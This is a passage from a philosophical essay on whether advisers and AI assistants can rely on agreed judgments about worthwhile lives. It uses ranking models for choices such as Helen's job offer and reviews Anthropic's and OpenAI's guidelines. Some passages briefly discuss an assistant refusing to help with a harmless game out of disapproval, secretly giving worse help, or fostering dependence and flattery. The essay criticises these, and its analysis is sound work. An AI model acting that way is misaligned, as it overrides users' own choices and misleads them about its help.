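Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. On the epistemic theory, one version is the first worthwhile one, but nobody can find out which. Degree theorists hold that "this game is worthwhile" becomes gradually truer along the series. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, so for games in the middle neither verdict is true. An adviser doesn't need to choose between these theories, because on all of them he would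 be wrong to give a confident verdict on version 50.

For a modest perfectionist, the vagueness of "uncontroversial" matters even more than the vagueness of "worthwhile". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, where a question has an answer but our means of finding it are inadequate, from absolute ones, where the uncertainty lies in the language. Suppose nobody knows what proportion of people would call Ruth's clicking game a waste of time. That is a relative borderline case, and a good survey would resolve it. But if the survey found that 85% would, no further survey could tell us whether 85% is enough to make the verdict uncontroversial, because people don't use the word precisely enough to fix a number.

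### Disagreement about what is disputed

People can also disagree about whether a judgment is disputed at all. One person thinks the matter is settled, while another thinks it is still open. This second-order dispute differs from vagueness, because people can agree that a vague case is unclear.

Haidt and Wolf nearly disagree about lawn mower racing. Haidt treats it as obvious that no one could be absorbed in racing mowers the way his student was absorbed in horse riding. Wolf suspects that mower racing is a poor source of meaning but thinks its worth is open to argument. Art is a more serious example. Mang thinks a state can safely rely on the judgment that aesthetic experience is valuable, while Wolf accepts that people can reasonably dispute the value of aesthetic expression. Making art is not the same as enjoying it, but someone who doubts the value of one may well doubt the value of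 the other.

People can disagree about whether a judgment is controversial because they have different groups in mind. A chess player whose friends all laugh at video games may believe that nobody seriously defends speedrunning, while a speedrunner may never have met anyone who attacks it. People may also disagree about whose objections count. If a man who has played clicking games for years says they are worthwhile, one listener may treat him as an expert while another thinks he is making excuses for himself. People may also use different tests for what is controversial, as Quong and Mang do when they disagree about whether friendship is.

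It seems better for a modest perfectionist to try to be right about how much people disagree than to act only on judgments that everyone agrees are uncontroversial. Under that stricter rule, the disagreement between Quong and Mang would exclude even friendship, which would leave him almost nothing. He should probably also treat a serious dispute about how much people disagree as a warning that he may have misjudged it. He can do both without winning the dispute, though he should not then tell Ruth that everyone agrees with him.

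### The safety margin and its cost

A modest perfectionist can allow for his own errors by staying silent even about pursuits that are merely near the border between clear and disputed cases, much as an engineer who is unsure how much weight a bridge can bear posts a limit well below her best estimate. If he then misjudges a case slightly, his verdict will still be fairly secure. Without that margin, the same mistake could lead him to give a disputed verdict.

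Anyone who sets a margin around the disputed cases still has to decide where it begins, and "near the border" is vague too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers deny that there are borderline cases of being borderline, partly because people don't ordinarily talk about them. Others reply that "borderline" behaves like any other vague word and leads to the same paradox. If they are right, no starting point for the margin is exactly correct. But the developer of an assistant could choose one anyway, just as legislators set the voting age at eighteen without believing that people become wiser on that day.

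Second-order disputes are harder to allow for, because people disagree about where the clear cases end. To avoid all of these disputes, the margin would have to cover every place where a thoughtful person draws the border. A single respected sceptic about art could then prevent the assistant from relying on the judgment that art is worthwhile, however many people disagreed with her.

The wider an adviser's margin, the fewer of Ruth's pastimes he can judge. With a narrow margin, he might stay silent about the bus tickets and speedrunning by herself. He would still call counting grass and the clicking game a poor use of twenty hours a week, and would call chess and speedrunning with others worthwhile. With a wider margin, he would also stop judging the clicking game and speedrunning with others. With a still wider one, he would have to stop judging grass-counting too, because Rawls thinks it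 can be good for the person who enjoys it. He could then tell Ruth only that chess is worthwhile, as long as she enjoys it.

Competitive chess players probably don't often need to hear that chess is worthwhile. People tend to ask about pursuits that they or their families have doubts about, and many of those lie near the border between worthwhile and worthless. A margin that excludes half of all pursuits could therefore leave an adviser with nothing to say about far more than half of the questions he gets.

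He could reduce the harm from mistaken verdicts by requiring more certainty before calling a pursuit worthless than before calling it worthwhile. If he wrongly tells a young musician that music is a waste of time, the musician may give up something that would have been very valuable to him and to other people. If he wrongly tells Ruth that her ticket collection is worthwhile, she loses some evenings that she enjoyed anyway. The difference in harm is smaller when a pursuit is expensive, since false encouragement could lead someone to lose her savings or her career.

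Unequal margins would also make it easier for users to infer the judgments an assistant withholds. If it readily praises chess but declines to judge clicking games, a user who asks about both will guess its opinion of the games. To prevent this, its developer could have it decline to judge any pastime, including chess. The safe zone would then contain broad goods such as friendship and knowledge, but no particular pastimes.

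## From agreed examples to choices between options

An adviser who won't judge any particular pastime may still be able to compare options by how much friendship, knowledge or achievement they offer. Someone choosing between two jobs needs a comparison more than a verdict on either one. Joseph Chan thinks some comparisons between ways of life are beyond reasonable dispute, and many perfectionists have since borrowed his example.

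### John and Mark

In a passage from 2000 that Kugelberg quotes, Chan describes two men. John is wise, upright and talented in music and philosophy, and he has a good family and a few very good friends. Mark is the addict who gives up every other good for drugs. Chan thinks no reasonable person would deny that John's way of life is more worthwhile. He calls this a local comparative judgment, meaning that it ranks one particular way of life above another without ranking all lives. We can accept it without deciding whether John lives better than a nun or a professional footballer.

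Chan concludes that the state may sometimes rely on such agreement to justify its policies. Other perfectionists have used similar examples against Quong. Timothy Fowler and Zofia Stemplowska, for instance, argue that if nobody with a plausible balance of values could prefer a life driven by drugs to a family man's life, then under Quong's own theory the state may sometimes act for perfectionist reasons.

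The comparison is easy because John has more of almost every good on philosophers' lists. Pleasure is the only one Mark might have more of, and Chan makes this unlikely by calling Mark's drug pleasures "elusive". If those pleasures were intense and reliable, a hedonist might prefer Mark's life, and everyone else would have to explain why family and friends outweigh so much pleasure.

### "Better than Mark's" does not mean good

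Kugelberg grants that many people would prefer John's life but denies that this can justify perfectionist policies. One of his objections is that the comparison concerns only relative value. People can agree that John's life is better than Mark's without agreeing that John's is good or that Mark's is bad, since one life can be better than another when both are good or both are bad.

He gives the example of Natalie, who has no family or close friends and knows nothing about philosophy or classical music, but enjoys going to church every Sunday. Perhaps every reasonable person would agree that her life is better than Mark's, but it wouldn't follow that the state may promote churchgoing. If the state could promote any activity that makes a life better than Mark's, it could promote almost anything. Nathan spends his Sundays playing video games, and nobody can tell from the verdict on John and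 Mark whether John's life is better than Nathan's or Natalie's.

Kugelberg makes the same point about reasons for laws. One lawmaker supports a law because the devil wants it, and another because it would produce the most pleasure. Most people would think the second lawmaker has the better reason, but non-hedonists might still think it a bad one.

He concedes that if the state had to discourage either John's way of life or Mark's, and could do nothing else, the comparison would justify discouraging Mark's. But he argues that states hardly ever face this choice, because they can support an unlimited range of other lives.

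This concession matters more for advice than for policy. A woman with two job offers and a deadline on Friday may have only two options, and she can choose well between them without knowing whether either job is good in absolute terms. The objection about relative value is therefore weaker against an adviser than against a government, but it still has some force because people often overlook options. If both jobs would make her miserable, she should probably keep looking, and an adviser who only compared them wouldn't tell her that.

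### Whole lives and their parts

Kugelberg also objects that a verdict on whole lives doesn't transfer to their parts. A state can't promote the whole of John's life, only parts of it, for example by subsidising opera or giving families a tax break. It can discourage Mark's way of life by banning drugs or warning people about them. But John and Mark differ in many ways, and people who prefer John's life may disagree about which differences matter.

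John's life would still seem far better than Mark's if he had no interest in music, or none in philosophy, or if he had a bad habit, such as losing a little money on horses every week. So the agreement about John and Mark doesn't support the claim that music makes a life better, any more than it supports the claim that betting does. As Kugelberg says, the state can't spend the money for a new music hall on galleries, football stadiums or housing, so a government needs a reason to favour music in particular.

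People also have to change their lives one part at a time. Mark can't simply adopt John's life, but he could ring his brother or learn the piano. An adviser who knew only that John's life was better wouldn't know which of these to suggest.

A perfectionist could avoid this problem by comparing lives that differ in only one respect, as in Fletcher's test with the extra friendship. If people then prefer the same life, their agreement is about friendship. But the adviser has only the judgment he started with, that friendship adds something to a life. He still can't say whether a friendship is worth what someone would give up for it, because Fletcher's test keeps everything else the same.

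### Judging Mark's life directly

Perfectionists can reply that the comparison isn't essential, because we judge directly that Mark's life is bad and John's is good, and seeing them side by side only makes this more vivid. Kugelberg answers that this reply leads back to the dispute about who counts as reasonable. He also says that if the direct judgment of Mark's life is what matters, mentioning John is "merely a rhetorical distraction".

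The reply seems right about Mark. Most people wouldn't need to hear about John before judging that Mark was living badly, and Mang likewise judges some ways of life "impoverished" without comparing them with better ones. Such a judgment isn't merely relative, so the example of Natalie and Nathan doesn't count against it. Since Mark lacks nearly everything, an adviser can also be fairly confident that more of almost any good on the list would benefit him.

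The reply is less convincing about John. People who think Mark's life is bad may still disagree about how good John's is, because they value music, philosophy and family life differently. Even if both direct verdicts were secure, they would only sort lives into good and bad. Most people who ask for advice about a choice have two tolerable options, and these verdicts can't rank them.

### What an unweighted list can rank

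An adviser could instead go through the list of goods and check which option offers more of each. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every listed respect and better in at least one. If a new job offers a woman more friendship, knowledge and achievement than her present one, it dominates her present job on those three goods. The adviser can then recommend it without saying how much each good matters or measuring any of them, since he needs to know only which job offers more of each.

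John dominates Mark in this sense, at least if we leave pleasure off the list. We can start with a simple model of how often dominance would settle a choice. Suppose an adviser scores two options on n goods, there are no ties, and each option is equally likely to score higher on each good, regardless of the results on the others. The chance that a particular option wins on every good is (1/2)^n. The other option has the same chance, so the probability that either dominates is 2 × (1/2)^n, or 2^(1−n).

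For three goods this is 25%. For five it is about 6%, and for seven, the number on Finnis's list, it is under 2%.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because in real life an option that is good in one way is often good in others. A friendly workplace may also be one where people teach each other things and finish what they start. A serious illness can make it harder to see friends, study and work all at once. When scores rise and fall together, one option is more likely to win on every good, and if they moved together perfectly, one option would always dominate.

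The table shows the results when every pair of goods has a moderate correlation of 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Number of goods | Chance of dominance, independent scores | Chance of dominance, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 25% |

The chances in the table are for two options picked at random, but people don't ask for advice about random pairs. If one job is better in every way that someone cares about, she will usually take it without asking anybody. The choices she finds hard tend to require giving up some of one good to get more of another. Dominance is probably much rarer among these choices than in the table.

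There are exceptions. People sometimes choose an option they know is worse in every respect, out of fear or habit, and hearing someone say that it is worse may help them. Others may not have noticed that it is worse.

A longer list makes dominance rarer still. When there are no ties, adding a good can destroy dominance but never create it. For the woman with the phone game, an evening with friends might beat an evening of the game on friendship, knowledge and achievement. But several philosophers also list pleasure, and if she would enjoy the game more, adding pleasure means that neither evening dominates. A developer who adds goods so that fewer people feel their values have been left out therefore also makes the list less useful for ranking options.

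### A distant job

Suppose Helen, a hospital pharmacist, is offered a research post six hours from everyone she knows. An adviser scores each option out of ten for friendship, knowledge and achievement, and Helen agrees with the scores, which are invented for this example.

| Option | Friendship | Knowledge | Achievement | Average with equal weights | Average if friendship counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
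| Take the distant job | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| Stay | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5.67 | 6.25 |

Neither option dominates, because the job is better for knowledge and achievement but worse for friendship. With equal weights, the job comes out slightly ahead. In the last column, where friendship has a weight of 0.5 and the other two goods have 0.25 each, staying wins clearly. If knowledge and achievement have equal weights, staying wins once friendship's weight passes 0.375, which is not much more than a third.

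Two people could agree on every fact of Helen's situation, and that all three goods are good, but still give her opposite advice. Neither would have to hold an unusual view. One would only have to think friendship somewhat more important than the other does.

An adviser who gives every good the same weight is not neutral, because equal weights are themselves a view about how much the goods matter. Their effect also depends on the scale used for each good. If the adviser had scored friendship out of 20 and the other goods out of 10, Helen's friendship scores would be 6 and 16. The totals would then be 21 for the job and 25 for staying, so staying would win even with equal weights. No fact about friendship determines whether its scale should run to 10 or to 20.

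The adviser could ask Helen how much each good matters to her and use her answers as weights. That may well be the most sensible approach, but a neutral adviser could do it too. A perfectionist who thinks the goods have an importance that doesn't depend on Helen's opinion would have to say how important each one is.

### Limits on the weights

A modest perfectionist might compromise by ruling out extreme weights without claiming to know the right ones. He would then recommend an option only if it ranks first under every remaining set of weights.

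Suppose he requires each of the three goods to have at least a fifth of the total weight, so that none can have more than three-fifths. If the differences between options are independent across the goods and follow a bell curve with the same spread on each, he can rank about 58% of random pairs, compared with 25% using dominance alone. Raising the minimum to three-tenths lets him rank about 88%.

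For example, a hospital in the next town might offer Helen a post that scores 7 for friendship, 7 for knowledge and 8 for achievement. Taking it doesn't dominate staying, because she would see her friends slightly less. But it scores higher overall unless friendship has at least two-thirds of the weight, so an adviser who requires each good to have at least a fifth can recommend it. Most people would probably agree with the recommendation.

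The same limits don't settle the choice between the distant job and staying. Staying ranks higher if friendship has three-fifths of the weight and the other two goods have a fifth each, but the job ranks higher if achievement has the three-fifths instead. Raising the minimum weight for each good to three-tenths isn't enough either, because staying still ranks higher when friendship has four-tenths, and the job does when achievement has four-tenths. The adviser can rank this pair only if he fixes the weights almost exactly or decides whether friendship matters more than achievement.

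The limits are also controversial, even when they look mild. Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list, so he would reject a rule that gives it a fifth of the weight. A scholar who has happily given most of her life to her subject might think a fifth is too much for friendship, while a devoted mother might think three-fifths is too little for close relationships. Rawls counts such disagreement about weights and priorities among the burdens of judgment.

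Tighter limits settle more choices, but they rely on claims that thoughtful people dispute. A developer could look for limits so loose that almost nobody would reject them, such as a rule that achievement can't count for everything, but these would add few rankings. That rule might help with a man who plans to give up all his friends for a slightly better job title, but it wouldn't help with Helen.

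### Gaus on shared values and conclusive reasons

The philosopher Gerald Gaus turned disagreement about weights into a general argument against perfectionist policies. As Mang reports it, Gaus begins with the idea that people are free and equal moral persons. Nobody is naturally under anyone else's moral authority, so anyone who coerces others owes them a justification they can accept by their own standards. Gaus then adds what Mang calls the conclusiveness requirement, which holds that a law or policy is morally justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has conclusive reason to accept it.

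Gaus uses the example of smoking. Smokers and non-smokers can all value health but disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage. A smoker who values health has a reason to support an anti-smoking policy, but the reason isn't conclusive if he thinks the pleasure outweighs the harm. Gaus concludes that anti-smoking policies are unjustified, as are almost all perfectionist policies, because people always disagree about how to rank values.

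If this argument works, agreement on a list of goods doesn't help a perfectionist much. Mang replies that a state can promote several goods without ranking them. A government that supports human relationships doesn't have to think that art or knowledge matters less, because it can support those as well. Many goods also have no serious rival. Someone who promotes knowledge or courage has to assume that knowledge is better than ignorance or that courage is better than cowardice, but few people would object to either assumption.

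Solitude is a harder case because it competes with human relationships. Mang says that if a state has to choose between them, it has more reason to promote relationships, since they are of considerable value to most citizens and solitude is that valuable to fewer of them. This doesn't imply that relationships are better in themselves, and Mang accepts that solitude may be worth more to a hermit.

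People may also disagree about how much support each kind of art, music or sport should get. Mang suggests independent bodies or voluntary organisations could decide this, and he advises them not to rely too much at first on their own views of which works are better. He thinks that the better we understand Chinese and Western painting, the harder it becomes to say which is more valuable.

This seems a good reply on behalf of governments. Budgets are limited, so officials must still decide how much to spend on each good, but they can divide the money in a way many people find fair without deciding which good matters most. Mang accepts that discouraging addiction does require a ranking, so his reply doesn't cover it.

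Individuals can't always divide their time between worthwhile options. Helen can spend Tuesday evenings with friends and Thursday evenings studying, and an adviser can encourage both without ranking them, but she can't live in two cities at once. Mang's argument about solitude doesn't help her choose either, because it depends on how many citizens would benefit, and what most people gain from friendship doesn't determine how much of it she should give up for this job.

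However, Gaus's requirement applies to coercion, and an adviser who tells Helen what he thinks doesn't coerce her, so he doesn't need a reason that is conclusive for every rational person. Gaus is still right that people can share a value without agreeing on what is worth giving up for it. That is enough to make most opinions about Helen's choice controversial, even if hearing them wrongs nobody.

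Mang explains in his thesis that Gaus later changed his view and came to favour a "convergence" model, in which a law is justified if reasonable people with different perspectives all have their own reasons to support it. Those reasons may include beliefs about the good life. Mang thinks this model would still rule out perfectionist policies in almost every case. An adviser who recommends an option only if it comes out best on every permitted set of weights uses a similar test. People with very different priorities could each accept that Helen should take the post in the next town, one because of her friends and another because of the research, but they wouldn't all accept that she should take the distant job.

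### When no option is better

Advisers may disagree about Helen's choice because some weigh the goods involved incorrectly. There may also be no correct way to weigh them, and neither option may be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Finnis and Joseph Raz for the idea that some goods, perhaps including friendship and understanding, are roughly equal or incomparable in value.

Ruth Chang, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Things are incommensurable if no single scale of units can measure them precisely, and incomparable if nobody can compare them at all. Incommensurable things may still be comparable. No one can measure kindness in units, but we can often tell that one colleague is kinder than another. So the fact that Helen's friendship scores are invented doesn't show that her options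 are incomparable.

Chang also rejects the argument that two things must be incomparable if one is better in some respects and worse in others, which is the situation when neither option dominates. If the distant job offered Helen a small increase in achievement but meant losing every friend she had, most people would say that staying was better. An adviser who finds no dominance therefore can't rank the options without weights, but this doesn't show that they have no ranking.

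A different argument starts from small improvements. Suppose that, after long thought, neither of Helen's options seems better. If they were equal, even a tiny improvement to one should make it the better option. But an extra £100 a year for the distant job would probably not settle the matter, so the options seem not to have been equal. Since neither was better, many philosophers conclude that they were incomparable.

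The argument assumes that if two things are comparable, the first must be better than the second, worse, or equally good. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, that they are "on a par". Options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Some philosophers prefer the simpler explanation that "better" is vague and Helen's choice is an unclear case, like the middle versions of the clicking game.

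Chang argues that a choice can be justified only if the alternatives are comparable, which gives her a practical reason to resist incomparability. On her view, Helen couldn't use practical reason to choose between her options if they were incomparable. Raz and Finnis use incomparability to explain how there can be many good lives and no best one. Someone who accepts incomparability could also say that Helen would have good reasons for either choice, even though neither set of reasons defeats the other.

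A modest perfectionist can't settle this dispute, and he should be careful not to take a side by accident. If he tells Helen that there is no right answer, he is making a substantive claim about her options, though it may sound humble, and anyone who thinks that one of them is better would deny it. He can more safely say that the goods almost everyone accepts don't determine which option she should take. That is true whether her options are on a par, incomparable, or ranked in a way that people can't agree on.

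### Wall's restricted neutrality

Perfectionists can also treat unrankable options as a reason for neutrality. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall sets out a restricted principle of state neutrality that a perfectionist could accept. It applies to ideals of the good that people in a society could adopt, that each have adherents there, and that reason can't rank as better or worse than one another. Under this principle, a state that aims to promote the good should be neutral between these ideals in its support.

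A state could follow the principle and still discourage lives that it judged worthless, which Raz thinks states may do. If reason can't rank a life of scholarship against a life centred on family and neighbours, the state would be neutral between them, but it wouldn't have to be neutral between either of these and Mark's. The two good lives don't have to be incomparable for the principle to apply. If Chang is right that they are on a par, neither is better than the other, so the state should still be neutral between them.

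Applied to advice, this would let an adviser decline to choose for Helen and remain a perfectionist. He could think that friendship and achievement are objectively good, that a life with neither is poor, and that he should not favour either of her two options.

It is hard to know when the principle applies. An adviser who claims that reason can't rank two ideals has to know a good deal about their value, and someone who thinks scholarship is the highest human activity will say the adviser is mistaken. *Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality* (2024) faces a similar difficulty. It defends neutrality on perfectionist grounds in some areas of social life, such as religion, language and speech, and concedes that deciding what neutrality requires in each area depends on controversial judgments about human goods.

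A modest perfectionist can't rely on controversial judgments, so he would need a broader version of Wall's principle. It would require him to be neutral between two options whenever there is no uncontroversial ranking of them, even if a true ranking exists. Suppose the distant job really is better for Helen, but only for reasons that many thoughtful people would dispute. Wall's principle would allow an adviser to recommend it, but the broader version would not. If dominance is as rare in real dilemmas as it seems to be, the broader version would make a modest perfectionist neutral about most of the choices people find hard.

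He could still advise Helen on how to carry out either choice. If she takes the distant job, ringing her old friends every week would be better for friendship than letting them drift away, and would barely reduce her knowledge or achievement. Taking the job and making the calls dominates taking the job without them, or very nearly does, so he can recommend the calls without knowing whether she should have taken the job.

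## What an assistant could do with the agreed judgments

A judgment too weak to rank Helen's two jobs may still be enough for an assistant to do something less ambitious, such as mention a third hospital that is hiring or warn her that she will have to make new friends in a strange town. The assistant presumes a different amount about what is good for her in each case, so it needs judgments of different strength.

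### Five ways to respond

Suppose the woman with the phone game asks an assistant how to raise her score faster. The table lists five possible responses, starting with the least presumptuous.

| Response | What the assistant might tell her | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as asked | Which upgrades to buy first | Nothing about the worth of the game |
| Mention an option | That some players meet at a café in her town | That she might like company, as many people do |
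| Voice a concern | That two years without her friends is probably a real loss | That friendship is good for most people, and probably for her |
| Recommend | That she should play less and ring an old friend | That she would gain more than she gave up |
| Decline to help | That it won't give tips for this game | That the game is bad enough to justify withholding help |

Declining to help presumes much more than declining to give a verdict. If she asks whether the game is worthless, the assistant can answer that people disagree without presuming much. But if it refuses to give her tips because it considers the game worthless, it acts on its own view of how she should spend her evenings instead of hers. It is hard to think of a case where worthlessness alone would justify refusing, since a worthless pursuit need not harm anyone. An assistant should refuse to help a man poison his neighbour's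 dog because that would harm the dog and the neighbour.

We can estimate how likely a judgment must be to hold for a particular user before the assistant acts on it. Suppose acting on the judgment brings her a benefit *b* if it is true of her and a harm *c* if it isn't, and let *p* be the probability that it is true. On average, acting does more good than harm if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, that is, if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*).

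Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is 10 for each response. Mentioning a café that doesn't interest her does a harm of 1, because she can ignore it, so the assistant needs a probability of only 1/11, or about 9%. A mistaken concern might do a harm of 5, because it is upsetting to hear that you are living badly, which raises the threshold to 33%. A mistaken recommendation might do a harm of 30, because she may follow it, which raises the threshold to 75%. A good recommendation probably helps more than a good hint, so the benefits would not really be equal, but the thresholds should usually still rise in this order.

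A modest perfectionist assistant should rely on a judgment only if it is uncontroversial as a claim about most people and likely enough to hold for the particular user. Even if the assistant is 80% sure that chess would be better for a user than a clicking game, it shouldn't recommend chess on that ground, because many people would dispute the judgment.

Even mentioning an option involves selection. A neutral adviser could tell a user about a café or, equally, about a casino. An assistant that always mentions choirs and walking groups and never mentions casinos is relying on a view about which options are worth the user's attention. In this case the view is easy to defend, because compulsive gambling harms most people who fall into it, while joining a choir rarely does anyone serious harm.

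### Means and worth

The woman asked only how to improve her score, and an assistant can tell her without any view of what makes a life good. If she had asked "Am I wasting my life?", she would have been asking for a judgment of worth.

Some users who ask how to do something have already judged what is worthwhile or worthless. If a man asks how to stop wasting his evenings on television, the assistant can suggest that he put the set in a cupboard. His wish to stop is reason enough to help, so the assistant doesn't have to agree that television is a waste of time.

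An assistant can also criticise a plan by the user's own standards. Suppose the woman wants a higher score so that she can finish the game and get her evenings back. If the game has no end, she needs to know that, and a neutral adviser would tell her.

Other requests are harder to classify. Suppose she asks how to fit twenty hours of the game a week around a full-time job. She is asking for means, but a useful answer has to mention what she would give up, and the assistant must choose whether to bring up sleep, friends or reading. It could reduce its influence by asking how she spends her week and then listing everything she would have to cut back.

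People who ask for a verdict may also want something else. A man who asks at three in the morning whether he has wasted his life may be depressed, or may have just lost his job. A list of worthwhile things would answer his question without helping him. The assistant would probably do better to start by asking what happened that day.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's account of how its AI assistant, Claude, should behave. Several Claude models contributed to it. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training.

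Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing and not just to what he wants at the moment, but without being paternalistic or imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals. To do both, Anthropic suggests that Claude draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. According to this wisdom, flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns are corrosive, and paternalism and moralising are disrespectful. Honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth show real care.

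This is close to modest perfectionism, because Anthropic appeals to what people widely accept, not to a theory of the good life. But most of these judgments are about how to treat someone, not about which lives are good. A friend who cuts you off from your other friends treats you badly even if solitude would have suited you, so you can call fostering isolation corrosive without thinking that a hermit lives badly. The remark about genuine connection commits Anthropic to more, because encouraging connection is hardly a way of caring for people unless connection is good for most of them.

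In many other places Anthropic wants Claude to defer to users and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is that person's. Users who only want to vent can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as nothing they write indicates that they are at risk.

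Anthropic generally holds what Claude does unprompted to a higher standard than what someone has asked it to do. Anthropic says this about avoiding harm, but it also applies to opinions about how to live. If the woman asks whether she is wasting her life, she has invited the assistant to raise a concern about her friends, but it needs a better reason to raise one if she only asks about her score.

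Anthropic's honesty standards also limit how an assistant may stay silent. Claude can keep an opinion to itself, but Anthropic calls giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". An assistant that won't judge the clicking game should therefore tell the woman so plainly instead of giving her a long list of qualifications. Anthropic also forbids Claude to give deliberately worse help while implying that it is doing its best, so an assistant that disapproved of the game could not secretly give her bad tips.

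OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it has changed the Spec substantially since the first version in 2024, partly in response to public feedback. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports two recent revisions. On 18 August OpenAI clarified how its models should interact with teenagers, and on 29 October it reorganised the whole document.

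OpenAI announced the October revision of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means improving people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals.

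None of these five values names a good such as friendship or achievement. Human agency comes closest, since Griffin and Rice both include autonomy among the goods. OpenAI is relying on a perfectionist judgment if it regards agency as something good for people that its models should promote, but a neutralist can accept agency as a limit on how models may treat people. These two readings would lead to different advice for someone who doesn't want to choose for herself, such as a novice who has vowed to obey her abbess and may not want an assistant to make her more independent.

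One of OpenAI's examples, as described by Infobae, fits Helen well. A model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. The weight given to each priority then comes from Helen, and she can correct one that she mentioned a year ago and no longer has.

The table sorts the main provisions into those that rely on a judgment about what is good or bad for people and those that defer to the user.

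| Company | What the assistant should do | Type of provision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing | Broad good, with no content specified |
| Anthropic | Encourage genuine connection and avoid fostering isolation | Broad good and clear bad |
| Anthropic | Care that someone who relies on it for emotional support also has other support | Broad good |
| Anthropic | Express concern about a dangerous but legal plan, then respect the decision | A concern about harm, followed by deference |
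| Anthropic | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Defers to the user's considered view |
| OpenAI | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | Either a broad good or a form of deference |
| OpenAI | Compare job offers by the user's stated priorities | Defers to the user |

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers. Several considerations already point the same way, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The philosophers' example of addiction has the same fault. The addict is ill, compelled and unhappy, so a model trained on this example of worthlessness would not learn what to tell an addict who has none of these problems.

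Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so a user may get more moralising or flattery than either company intends.

### Dependence on the assistant

Some of a developer's decisions affect every user, including those who never ask the assistant about their lives. The developer decides whether the assistant ends each reply with a question that invites another message, whether it messages someone who hasn't opened the app for a week, and whether a companion character tells users that she missed them.

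Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It compares Claude to a trusted friend, whom we go back to because he adds something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Some reliance is fine. A person who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and would endorse relying on Claude if she thought about it. If she has said she wants to become a better programmer, she might not endorse that reliance.

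The test of what a user would endorse on reflection resembles the desire theorist's appeal to what people would want under suitable conditions, so it doesn't require a list of goods. It also has the same weakness, because nobody can observe what she would endorse. A company that earns money from her reliance on its assistant has a reason to guess that she would endorse that reliance.

A developer can justify leaving out a feature that encourages dependence by assuming only that many users would object to it if they understood how it worked. The developer doesn't have to believe that friends are better than chatbots. Adding a feature that sends people back to their friends requires a stronger assumption. A weekly reminder to call someone could help a user who has drifted away from people, but it would be cruel to a housebound woman whose friends have all died. The judgment that friendship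 is good for most people might be secure enough to justify such a reminder, if users could easily turn it off.

A developer may also encourage dependence by accident. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post about OpenAI's approach, explains that a model's behaviour reflects both explicit design decisions and how these generalise, which can have unintended results. The post predicts that people will form real emotional connections with ChatGPT, says these may shape how people relate to each other, and promises more evaluations of behaviour that could affect users emotionally.

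Developers who measure how an assistant affects its users have to decide which effects are bad. A perfectionist developer who accepts that friendship is a broad good has a reason to check whether heavy users see less of their friends. A neutral developer would check whether heavy users regret how much they use the product. If they see their friends less but regret nothing, only the perfectionist developer would have a reason to change the product. Agreed judgments may be more important for these product decisions than for advice, because the decisions affect far more people and don't require the assistant to tell anyone how to live.

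Anthropic leaves some of this to other companies. For example, Claude doesn't take on relationship personas by default, but a business that runs a companionship app can turn them on, within the bounds of honesty. Even then, Anthropic wants Claude to pay attention to the user's well-being.

### Whether good advice elsewhere compensates the hermit

Any default that suits most people will fail to suit some. Mang faces the same problem with state policy, and he answers it by comparing taxes to college fees. A college might spend part of its residents' fees on workshops on job interviews. A student determined to stay at university gets nothing from the workshops. If she judges them separately, which Mang calls the atomistic view, she may think the college has misused her money. He thinks she should take the holistic view and judge everything the fees pay for, which may include scholarships she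 can apply for.

Mang argues that a hermit should view the state's support for human relationships in the same way. The hermit may even gain more than most citizens from the policies as a whole, since he may be unusually able to enjoy art and literature. If a government can't avoid treating some group seriously unfairly, Mang thinks it has a strong reason to give that group a tax cut or some other benefit.

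Waldron objects that when officials subsidise one option over another, they are unfair to people whose choices give them no reason to favour it. Mang agrees about religion, since a state could not make up for promoting Christianity by promoting Islam the next year. But friendship and art don't conflict as religions do, so he thinks support for one can compensate people who get nothing from the other.

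The college analogy works fairly well for features that every user receives. If an assistant occasionally mentions local clubs, the hermit loses a few seconds, as the student loses a few pounds, but the same assistant may find him a rare book. He also has a reason to tolerate the feature for other people's sake. Mang makes this point about a taxpayer who gets nothing from art but should still recognise its importance to most people as a reason to fund it.

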